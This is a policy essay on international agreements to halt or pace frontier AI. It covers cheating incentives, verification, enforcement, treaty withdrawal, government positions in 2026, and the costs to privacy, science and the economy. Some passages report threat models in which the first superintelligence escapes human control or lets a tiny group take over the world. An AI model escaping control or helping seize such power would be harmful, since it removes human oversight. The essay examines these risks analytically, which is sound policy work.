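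Inspections can lower that figure. If they exposed cheating early enough for the victim to catch up, the victim's payoff might be 0.8 instead of 0. Restraint would then be the better choice whenever *p* was above 17%, so the two governments could begin with much less trust in each other.

If a state instead valued racing alone at 4, more than mutual restraint, racing would be its better choice whatever it expected the other state to do. Early warning for the victim would then not be enough. The response would also have to come before the training run finished and take away most of what the cheater hoped to gain.

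## Bringing states in and responding to violations

A government that wants an agreement to succeed may still stay out because it fears being the only one to comply. In the example above, a state that preferred mutual restraint valued holding back alone at 0, and had to be more than 50% sure that the other side would hold back before it would do so itself. That value may be too high, since Lawfare points out that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out with an opponent whose AI gave it unassailable military dominance. If the state values holding back alone at −8 instead, it has to be more than 90% sure.

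### When cheating pays

Now take the state that values racing alone above mutual restraint, and suppose that the other side complies. Let *G* be the value of cheating successfully and *q* the chance that others discover the cheating and stop it in time. If they do, both sides go back to an open race, worth 1. Cheating is then worth *q* + (1 − *q*)*G* on average. Restraint is worth 3, so it is the better choice if

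*q* > (*G* − 3) ÷ (*G* − 1)

| Value of successful cheating (*G*) | Chance of stopping it needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 33% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 98% |

The chance of stopping a secret project depends on how fast other states can act as well as how well they can detect it. Suppose a project needs 12 months, and each month there is a 10% chance that somebody exposes it. If other states can shut it down within three months of finding out, they have nine months to discover it and a 61% chance of doing so. If they need nine months to act, they must discover it in the first three months, and the chance falls to 27%. The same intelligence agencies would deter a state with a *G* of 4 in the first case but not in the second.

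Neither would deter a state with a *G* of 10, but punishment could lower the chance of detection needed to deter it. If discovery left the cheater with −2 instead of 1, that chance would fall from 78% to 58%, and 61% would be just enough.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what *G* is. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a contest in which states race even at a high risk of catastrophe, because everyone shares the risk and only the winner gets the prize. That logic is sound if the rival will build the dangerous system anyway, but it is much weaker if the rival has really stopped, because the cheater would then be creating the danger itself. If success is worth 10 and losing control of the AI is worth −20, a 10% chance of losing control cuts the average value of cheating to 7. A 25% chance cuts it to 2.5, which makes cheating worth less than restraint even if it is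 never detected.

Governments' beliefs about AI may therefore matter as much for compliance as inspectors' ability to detect violations. Governments may overestimate the advantage of winning the AI race. In the Perry World House collection, James Fearon argues that human-level AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If he is right, the state that loses the race could still deter the winner.

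### Why two countries are not enough

Scher and colleagues estimate that the next developer would need about six months to catch up if the United States paused AI development, and perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China paused together. After catching up, that developer would still have to reach superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long that would take.

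A country that slows down instead of stopping can hold back for longer before its rival catches up, but the total delay still equals its lead. If the United States is six months ahead and works at half of China's speed, China draws level after 12 months. By then the United States has made six months of progress, so the frontier is six months behind where it would have been, the same delay as if the United States had stopped.

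The six-month estimate assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress, which is doubtful. In *America First*, the blogger mtslive asks whether the United States could pace AI alone, given that it is the only country that can produce a frontier model. To the extent that Chinese developers learn from American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and six months would be an underestimate. The real figure would still fall short of the decades that a long halt needs.

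Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow if Washington and Beijing lead, partly because of those two countries' influence and partly because other governments will come to understand the risks. They suggest first offering reluctant states benefits, such as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country without its own data centres might get a guaranteed share of a monitored one for its hospitals and universities, which would keep the chips under supervision and give the country something to lose by leaving. Another benefit is security, since a state that gives up a military technology will want protection from anyone who doesn't. Economic sanctions come next, along with export controls that keep chips and chip-making machines from non-members.

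This could work on a country that has nothing the regime needs, but some countries have a great deal that it needs. Friedman criticises Plan A's assertion that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy", and expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union to bargain over exemptions, access to technology, security guarantees and their industries' profits. The Dutch government could hold up chip tracking everywhere by refusing inspectors access to ASML, and South Korea could do much the same by refusing them access to its memory chip makers. The two superpowers could put heavy pressure on either country, but they would probably have to offer concessions as well.

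They may also compete for followers. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. China could use those ties to bring countries into an agreement or to supply countries that stayed out.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, considers the whole effort futile, arguing that no major power will restrict itself while adversaries advance openly or in secret. That is a strong objection to a unilateral pause or an unverified promise, but under a verified agreement each side stops only while it can see that the other has stopped. Thierer's point about secrecy still applies to any development that inspectors can't see.

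### Plan A as a bargain

Under Plan A, inspectors would make nearly all compute visible, and each side would be able to destroy the other's. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, Buteau explains that under this "mutually assured compute destruction", large data centres would be built where the other side could disable a defecting country's chips before it gained a decisive advantage. Friedman notes a proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, and remarks that it treats both host countries as convenient locations.

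The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* uses an example from the scenario to show why the lack of a dispute procedure matters. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI keep acquiring abilities after its release. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten each other and yell until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both sides.

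That leaves the deal incomplete, according to the critique, since a government about to give a rival power over its economy would want a rule for such cases before signing. The critique suggests that the gap is probably deliberate, because any tie-break that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would give other countries the deciding vote.

A member of the AI Futures Project who helped write the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better one. They also argued that research transparency and mutual vulnerability would improve on the status quo even if governments had to improvise case by case. That argument is a reasonable defence of the plan against an unregulated race, but it doesn't address the worry that governments would refuse to sign.

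Friedman thinks the deeper problem is who keeps the lead. Plan A gives China access to algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier, and those are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Suppose Washington insisted on a lead of at least six months, and Beijing would accept at most three. They could not reach a deal even if perfect verification let both sides measure the lead exactly.

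China might also see no need for an agreement. The critique puts the American lead at perhaps eight months but lists many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation. A confident rising power might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it does not expect. The author replied that if China does catch up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal, since the party that is falling behind always does. But both countries have to want a deal at the same time. This reasoning implies that the best time to negotiate is when neither side is sure who will win, and that period may be brief.

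Friedman adds that the plan assumes each country has the other's strengths. The American government would have to direct private industry as quickly as Beijing can, and the Chinese state would have to open itself to audits as American companies do. Plan A presents the deal as a recommendation and reports its authors' individual estimates, which give it only a 3–15% chance of happening. Combined with their estimate of a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years, that leaves roughly a 2–8% chance that the deal happens and stays in good order for a decade.

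### From questions to force

A response normally starts with questioning the suspected state and asking to inspect. If the answers are unsatisfactory, Scher and colleagues propose diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and then other means of disrupting the project, depending on how far it has got. The speeds in this table are rough judgements.

| Response | How soon it could work | What it would miss |
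|---|---|---|
| Questions and inspection | days | everything, if the state refuses |
| Cutting power or chip licences at a monitored site | hours | hidden chips |
| Ending sales of chips and parts | years, as chips wear out | chips already installed |
| Economic sanctions | months to years | the project itself, unless the government gives in |
| Sabotage | hours, after long preparation | copies of the model stored elsewhere |
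| Military attack | hours or days after the decision | copies of the model, and what the staff know |

Sanctions are the usual tool, but they look too slow for most violations. The UN Security Council first imposed them on Iran over its nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran accepted detailed limits on the programme in July 2015. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in nine and a half months. Sanctions might still deter a government from breaking the rules in the first place, if it believed they would be imposed and would do serious harm.

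Sabotage and force have worked faster against nuclear programmes, but the effects have rarely been permanent. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Iraq expanded its secret weapons work. An attack on a data centre could do more lasting damage, because the victim might not be able to buy new chips. But if the training run had finished, somebody might already have taken the weights elsewhere.

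All of these measures are much harder to use against the United States or China, because each can veto UN sanctions and has nuclear weapons. If either violates the agreement, the realistic penalty is that the other resumes its own AI development, which the agreement was meant to prevent. Plan A's threat to destroy compute is meant to be a harsher penalty than a resumed race but a milder one than war.

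### Acting on a false alarm

A state that sees signs of a violation has to decide how to respond before it is certain. Suppose it would lose 5 units of value from a strike that destroyed both sides' data centres, and 20 from ignoring a real violation. It would then do better to strike whenever the chance of a real violation was above 25%.

Now suppose a serious violation happens in one year out of 50. Monitoring catches 90% of violations but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other years. Over 1,000 years, there would be 18 true alarms and 49 false ones. Striking would look like the better choice after every alarm, yet 73% of the strikes would hit a state that had kept its word.

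If a second, independent inspection with the same error rates also found a violation, the chance that it was real would rise to 87%. If the inspection found nothing, the chance would fall to about 4%. The slow early steps on the ladder are therefore very useful when there is time for them. There isn't time at a site that can finish a forbidden run in seven hours, which is another reason to prevent large groups of chips from working together.

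The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows what can happen when governments don't wait for inspectors to finish. UN inspectors had been back in the country for less than four months and wanted more time. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and found no stockpiles of the weapons they had gone to war over.

Nuclear deterrence depends partly on radar, which shows whether missiles are in the air. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* and the discussion below it point out that AI has no comparable signal, so a government would rely on experts known for disagreeing with each other. The discussion also raises the possibility of a deliberate false accusation. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain from an accusation that triggered the destruction of both sides' compute. Friedman worries more about panic than calculation. If a rival can destroy a country's data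 centres at any moment, that country has a reason to use them or seize the rival's first, whereas nuclear missiles on submarines can survive an attack, so their owner can wait.

Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House collection, sees the main danger in the long period of uncertainty before human-level AI arrives, when miscalculation is most likely, and suggests that faster development could make the world more stable. A halt would lengthen that period, but it could also reduce the uncertainty if each side could reliably learn from inspections how far the other had got. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, argues against hurrying because racing already leads developers to cut corners and could end in a catastrophic accident or a war.

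### Leaving an agreement

States can usually leave arms treaties after giving notice. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the INF treaty, which it accused Russia of violating. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August, and on 18 August the American military tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a kind the treaty had banned. It had evidently prepared the test while the treaty was still in force.

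Preparation would be easier still with AI chips, because they can be used for prohibited training without conversion. In a six-month notice period, 100,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 600 times the MIRI agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP for a training run. Notice would protect the other members only if the limits and inspectors stayed in place until the last day. Even then, the departing state could use the same chips to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP within a day of leaving.

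Destroying the chips would give far more warning of a breakout. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country trying to break out might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because people would also lose the safe uses of AI, and they are optimistic that verification and determined enforcement can make up for the shorter warning that comes with keeping the chips.

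An agreement can also weaken while it is formally in force. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. On-site inspections had stopped almost six years earlier, at the start of the pandemic, and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would keep to the limits on warheads. In the meantime, each country could count the other's missiles from space, but there is no such substitute for inspecting the inside of a data centre.

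Scher and colleagues describe how the agreement they propose might end. Leaders who suspected a covert project might have to weigh the risk that it would build superintelligence against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Friedman would rather begin with narrow obligations, concessions that a state can take back, and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader. Such laws matter especially in the United States, where presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress but cannot repeal a law that way.

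### Where governments stood in December 2026

Much of the pressure for an agreement came from inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, July 2026). IFP, which puts the number of people who signed the letter at over 1,300, found some evidence for its claim that companies are close to automating AI research, but considered the request vague enough to cover many different policies.

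*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists these appeals and notes that 11 weeks after the first, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

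The Trump administration has shown little interest in binding rules. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that after the September summit with Xi, Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's latest plan "regulatory capture" because only large companies could afford its fixed costs. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, which is a fair description of the White House's response but less so of that of Anthropic's main competitors.

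The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence has not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. The next Congress will have fewer Republicans after the party's losses in the midterm elections, but Trump will still be able to veto what it passes.

China's government has criticised the American appeals while accepting part of their premise. When asked about the calls to slow down, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). A day later he spoke of strengthening safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control, and said no country or company could solve the problem alone. Xinhua's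 *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also records China's support for the United Nations as the main channel. This position is hard to reconcile with the MIRI agreement, whose council would start with two members.

Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that American researchers warn about, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) credits China with the world's most detailed AI regulation, including mandatory registration and testing of models, and thinks China and the United States would both gain from sharing safety tests. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security institute that has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019, wants the two countries to work together on governance. Suspicion remains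 strong, however, and Asia Times quotes a view common among Chinese state media and commentators that Washington asked for talks because it feared it was losing.

The talks have produced channels and principles so far. In September the US and China agreed to a regular dialogue on AI, which they would call "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and to a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

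Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). AI in weapons is difficult to inspect, so it is hard to see how either side could check the other's compliance.

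Friedman's list of worthwhile early steps includes crisis hotlines and human control over the use of nuclear weapons, so the two countries have started on the gradual route. The next steps, such as notifying each other of large projects and admitting inspectors to declared civilian data centres, are harder. IFP recommends that the United States use the new dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. It also wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, to lengthen the American lead and gain leverage. Those controls already cause friction. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the November meeting as warm despite them and expects the two leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

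## Costs to privacy, liberty and competition

Some people would oppose a global regime even if every government agreed to join it. They argue that controlling AI everywhere would require mass surveillance and something close to a world government, and that these could be as dangerous as the AI.

### Bostrom's case for intrusive policing

The classic argument that a technology might require both comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it. Suppose anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and no punishment could deter them, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide.

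Stopping all of them would take extraordinary policing. In Bostrom's illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings, and officers intervene if it detects something suspicious. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people, that is $1.1 trillion a year, more than 500 times the roughly $2 billion calculated earlier for inspectors at a thousand data centres.

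The paper gives no overall verdict on whether to build such a system. Bostrom told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that it "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but describes what protection against such technologies would require.

Bostrom's argument for policing individuals applies to technologies that almost anyone could use. If only states or a few other powerful actors can use a technology, the main problem is getting them to cooperate, and Bostrom thinks it is less clear that domestic surveillance would help. He lists AI among the technologies that might cause this cooperation problem. He also thinks that restricting access to materials can work well, unless the materials are already everywhere. Frontier AI currently needs thousands of chips from a few factories, so states can restrict access to them. AI that people could train on a home computer would be much closer to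 Bostrom's hypothetical bomb made from glass and batteries, which almost anyone could build.

### The critics' case

In a study for the R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) rejects mass surveillance and a global regulator for AI, though he sees some merit in Bostrom's milder proposals, such as restricting access to key materials. He argues that a worldwide tracking system would lead to repressive controls on communication and movement without reliably preventing a catastrophe. In his view, no global body could persuade every government to let it in, and rogue states would break their promises. Such a regime could be both repressive and ineffective, since it could miss a secret laboratory and still burden everyone who obeyed the law.

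The study quotes *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (Tabarrok, 2022), which argues that global totalitarianism "is its own existential risk". Bostrom's own list of dangers supports this view. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

In *Existential security*, Hobson (2023) observes that many researchers treat existential risks as hard facts and security as attainable and good. This criticism is a useful warning for AI, because nobody can measure the risk that would justify the controls, and whoever has the authority to assess it gains a lot of power.

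Surveillance can also do harm when nobody abuses it. Citizen Lab's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) summarises an article by Jon Penney and Bruce Schneier, who argue that AI-powered mass surveillance will have a chilling effect that undermines democracy unless governments make the right choices. People who believe they are being watched tend to avoid lawful but unpopular speech. Their argument concerns AI surveillance in general, so it applies to a chip regime only if the regime monitors what people say or do.

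### Where the burden reaches the public

In a July 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander answered critics who had called Plan A an Orwellian dystopia. He compared chip rules with the regulation of addictive medicines. He argued that such rules mostly affect factories and large companies, and that people already accept closer monitoring elsewhere, such as banks' checks on their customers' payments.

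Whether Alexander is right depends on which part of the regime is in question:

| Part of the regime | Who bears the burden | What officials could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | manufacturers, dealers, owners of large clusters | who has the chips, and where |
| Data-centre inspection | operators, and possibly their customers | from chip counts alone to everything customers send |
| Monitoring of researchers' devices | perhaps tens of thousands of people | their work, and possibly their private lives |
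| Screening of prompts | everyone who uses AI | what people ask and are told |
| Limits on consumer hardware | buyers of phones and computers | nothing, if the chips cannot train AI |

Alexander's argument is strongest for chip registration. Few individuals own anything near the MIRI agreement's limit of 16 H100s, and most households would not notice a small price rise. Alexander says the price of a given amount of computing power falls 30% a year, so a 5% increase would cancel out only about seven weeks of progress.

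His comparison with medicines is not entirely reassuring, because he concedes that the rules for controlled drugs cause missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages, which harm patients who have done nothing wrong. A shortage of approved computing capacity could similarly harm hospitals that own no chips themselves.

The effect of data-centre inspection on privacy depends on the method. Inspectors can count chips, remove cables or limit traffic without reading any customer's data. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, argues that oversight could rely on telemetry, such as measurements of how much computation took place, collected by software that anyone could examine. Network taps that copy readable traffic are much more intrusive. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, objects that governments could use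 the plan's taps to read nearly everything people do with AI, and compares this to giving the government physical access to every file on a person's computer.

Monitoring researchers affects fewer people but is more intrusive. Scher suggests monitoring software on work devices and, if that is not enough, secure workplaces without personal phones. Intelligence agencies might also examine researchers' financial records and interview people close to them. Employees with security clearances accept some of this when they take the job, but a researcher whose field became restricted 20 years into their career would not have agreed to it.

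When the regime screens prompts, the burden passes to the public, because reviewers read conversations that broke no rule. In the earlier example, they had to check a million innocent requests a day. At one minute each, that would take about 2,100 people working eight hours a day.

Companies already do some screening. Alexander gives the example of OpenAI, which banned an account over posts about gun violence months before its owner carried out a mass shooting that killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, but company leaders decided against it. Chats are therefore already less private than many users assume. Government access could still be harmful, because governments can imprison people and users can't switch to another government.

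Plan A offers some protection through "zero data retention", under which a service does not keep users' conversations. According to the critique, the plan would limit this protection to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million would offer only probabilistic protection, and up to 100 billion would offer none. If all three groups reached their limits, about one chip in a million would offer full protection. At the rate assumed earlier for a model with 13 billion weights, those 100,000 chips could still answer about one short request a day for everyone on Earth. That might be enough for a private question about an illness, but not for an AI assistant that works all day.

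Discussing the critique, a member of the AI Futures Project replied that the plan would still work if it allowed much more private use, and even without the ban on new open-weight models. If so, the project could remove much of the objection by changing the plan. Another participant pointed out that the American government can already obtain conversations held on company servers. A third answered that the government normally has to demand those conversations from a company and give a reason, whereas Plan A would give it direct access through the hardware.

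Limits on consumer hardware need not involve surveillance. Plan A would instead require manufacturers to redesign chips or pay for permits. But if people became able to do dangerous training on computers they already owned, the regime would have to monitor those computers or give up on controlling them. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and say it is "certainly not morally desirable".

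A powerful gaming card is roughly a sixth as fast as an H100, so the limit of 16 H100s equals about 96 such cards. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the limit would have to shrink to one gaming card after about four years to remain equally strict, or after two years if it fell tenfold a year. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly to prevent this, so their plan would restrict some researchers now rather than monitor everybody's computers later.

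### Effects on scientific freedom

According to the R Street study, researchers would avoid useful work if officials were watching them and might leak their ideas. The study also argues that inspectors could not monitor only harmful research, because the same basic science has good and bad uses. They would have to examine everything a scientist was doing to judge which uses were likely.

In October 2014, the American government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, and officials exempted ten of them over the next three years. The exemptions suggest that the pause was too broad at first, but that a regulator can correct such mistakes. AI has far more researchers than this field and changes faster, so a similar error rate would disrupt much more work.

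Scher and colleagues hope that restrictions can be narrow, with negligible harm outside AI, but they accept that the rules may have to be somewhat broad within it. A vague boundary would also discourage permitted research, because a student choosing a thesis topic could avoid all risk of prosecution by staying well away from the boundary. Clear published examples of permitted research, quick answers to questions, and a way for researchers to appeal to someone other than the inspectors would help.

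### Abuse and safeguards

Supporters of these controls acknowledge that governments could misuse them. Sastry and Heim (2024) warn that poorly designed controls on compute could harm privacy, damage the economy and centralise power. Scher's paper lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the risks of monitoring researchers. For example, a government could label a critic's work restricted research, then search the critic's home and describe this as treaty compliance.

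Powers can also spread beyond their original purpose. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States gave investigators wider power to demand business records relevant to terrorism. A 2013 leak revealed that the government was using this power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised this. The power was due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until 2020, so an expiry date is a weak safeguard unless legislators are willing to let the power lapse.

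The regime could also favour large companies, even if its officials were honest. The joint American and Chinese inspection post described earlier would cost about $2 million a year, which is 0.06% of the price of the chips at a site with 100,000 H100s but 65% at a site with 100. Unless governments paid, small operators would have to move their chips into somebody else's data centre or close. A full halt would also protect today's leading companies, because no new competitor could train a better model.

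Plan A would instead increase competition if it worked. With published research and a common limit on compute, other companies could catch up. Alexander reports the plan's prediction that in 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. But he worries that a government might adopt the parts that concentrate power, such as the ban on new open-weight models, and leave out the parts that spread it.

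Leaks are another danger, because a regime would collect valuable secrets in a few places. If each of 10,000 inspectors had a 0.1% chance per year of leaking something important, there would be about ten such leaks a year. Anyone who stole the register of chips would also learn where most of the world's AI chips are.

Scher and colleagues propose multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards. Scher also suggests that an international judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve searches, a researcher's own government could oversee interviews, and automated reviewers could report only suspected violations. These safeguards would make it harder for one government to abuse the regime against another.

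Plan A's safeguards offer less protection against something both governments want. A participant in the discussion of Plan A argues that any plan to manage AI without concentrating power could be changed slightly to give more power to whoever carries it out. For example, Washington and Beijing could keep Plan A's inspections and drop its privacy rules. An AI Futures Project member had already conceded that governments might do this, but argued that other plans have the same weakness and that Plan A at least spreads frontier AI among more companies and countries.

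Physical limits on what monitoring equipment can do may be safer than legal ones. If a tap copies readable traffic, a government could use it for spying by changing its software. Equipment that only limits the flow of encrypted data gives officials no readable conversations, so they would have to install new equipment to spy. This is a good reason to prefer rules on training, which inspectors can enforce without reading content, for as long as such rules are enough.

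### Power without a regime

The main reply to these worries is that an unregulated race could concentrate power even more. Scher and colleagues expect that on the present path, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, if anybody could control it. The AI Futures Project warns that a tiny group could have the world's only superintelligent systems for some months, and that some of the options those systems offered would amount to taking over the world. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* argues more mildly that power may gather among model developers, chip suppliers and data-centre owners, which would threaten the sovereignty of places that depend on them, particularly the European Union.

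This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close and the first group to build it gains a decisive lead. If progress is slower, or several companies advance at a similar pace, competition may limit each company's power, while a regime would give two governments new powers immediately. Someone who thinks a race has a 10% chance of ending in permanent dictatorship and a regime has a 3% chance should prefer the regime on these grounds. They should prefer the race if the figures are reversed, but nobody has good evidence for either number.

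Even under a halt, governments could keep using existing AI models to watch their citizens, so preventing superintelligence would not remove the danger that Penney and Schneier describe.

### What it might cost the economy

Scher and colleagues list lost benefits and costs to industry and financial markets as drawbacks of their agreement, but they give no figures. A rough calculation suggests that hardware would be a small part of the total cost. The world's frontier AI chips are worth about $630 billion at the price used earlier. If they last five years, leaving all of them idle would waste about $126 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output. If monitoring reduced their output by 8%, as in the earlier example, the loss would be about $10 billion a year, not counting the monitoring equipment. Investors could lose far more, because the value of AI companies depends heavily on models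 they have yet to build.

The largest cost would probably be the delay of benefits, which is also the hardest to estimate. Suppose the world economy would grow 3% a year under a halt and faster without one. The table shows how much smaller the economy would be after ten years with a halt than without one.

| Extra growth from new AI | Loss of annual output after ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points a year | 1% |
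| 1 percentage point a year | 9% |
| 10 percentage points a year | 60% |

The cost in the first row would be modest for avoiding a serious risk, while the cost in the last row would be the greatest economic sacrifice in history. People who expect AI to transform the economy therefore have to accept that a halt would have a high economic cost, although many of them also see the greatest danger in going ahead.

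Delaying AI could also lead to deaths that it would have prevented. About 60 million people die each year. If new AI could prevent 5% of those deaths (an invented figure), a ten-year delay would result in 30 million deaths. Reducing the risk of human extinction by about 0.4 percentage points would save as many people on average, counting only those alive today. A halt would therefore save more lives than it lost if the risk is anywhere near 10% and the halt would remove much of it, but not if the risk is negligible. The MIRI agreement would reduce the loss by allowing existing models and exempting some medical AI.

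Plan A is meant to keep much of the growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox summarize it, only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036–37, and sales of compute permits would help to pay everyone a dividend. The plan would let robot and compute production grow at most fourfold a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, gives a limit of 80 million American robots in 2032 and a price of about $200,000 per robot permit. If every robot needed one, the permits would be worth $16 trillion, about half of America's present annual output. Most of that would be a transfer from robot owners to the public. The economy would lose whatever the missing robots could have produced, and the reviewer expects growth to slow significantly.

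Poorer countries own few AI chips, so they would lose little hardware. But they could lose more from delays in AI development, because they have fewer doctors and teachers and AI might supplement their work. They could still train modest models. A training run just below the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, or $1.4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A health ministry might be able to afford that for a model that works in local languages, though it would need approval.

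The rules could also make present inequalities permanent. Under the MIRI agreement, a country that wanted to start making AI chips would need the consent of both the United States and China to buy the chipmaking machines. Plan A would offer middle powers a share of compute for joining, but the poorest countries have little to bargain with. They have no say in the present race either, although a catastrophe caused by American or Chinese AI would affect them too.
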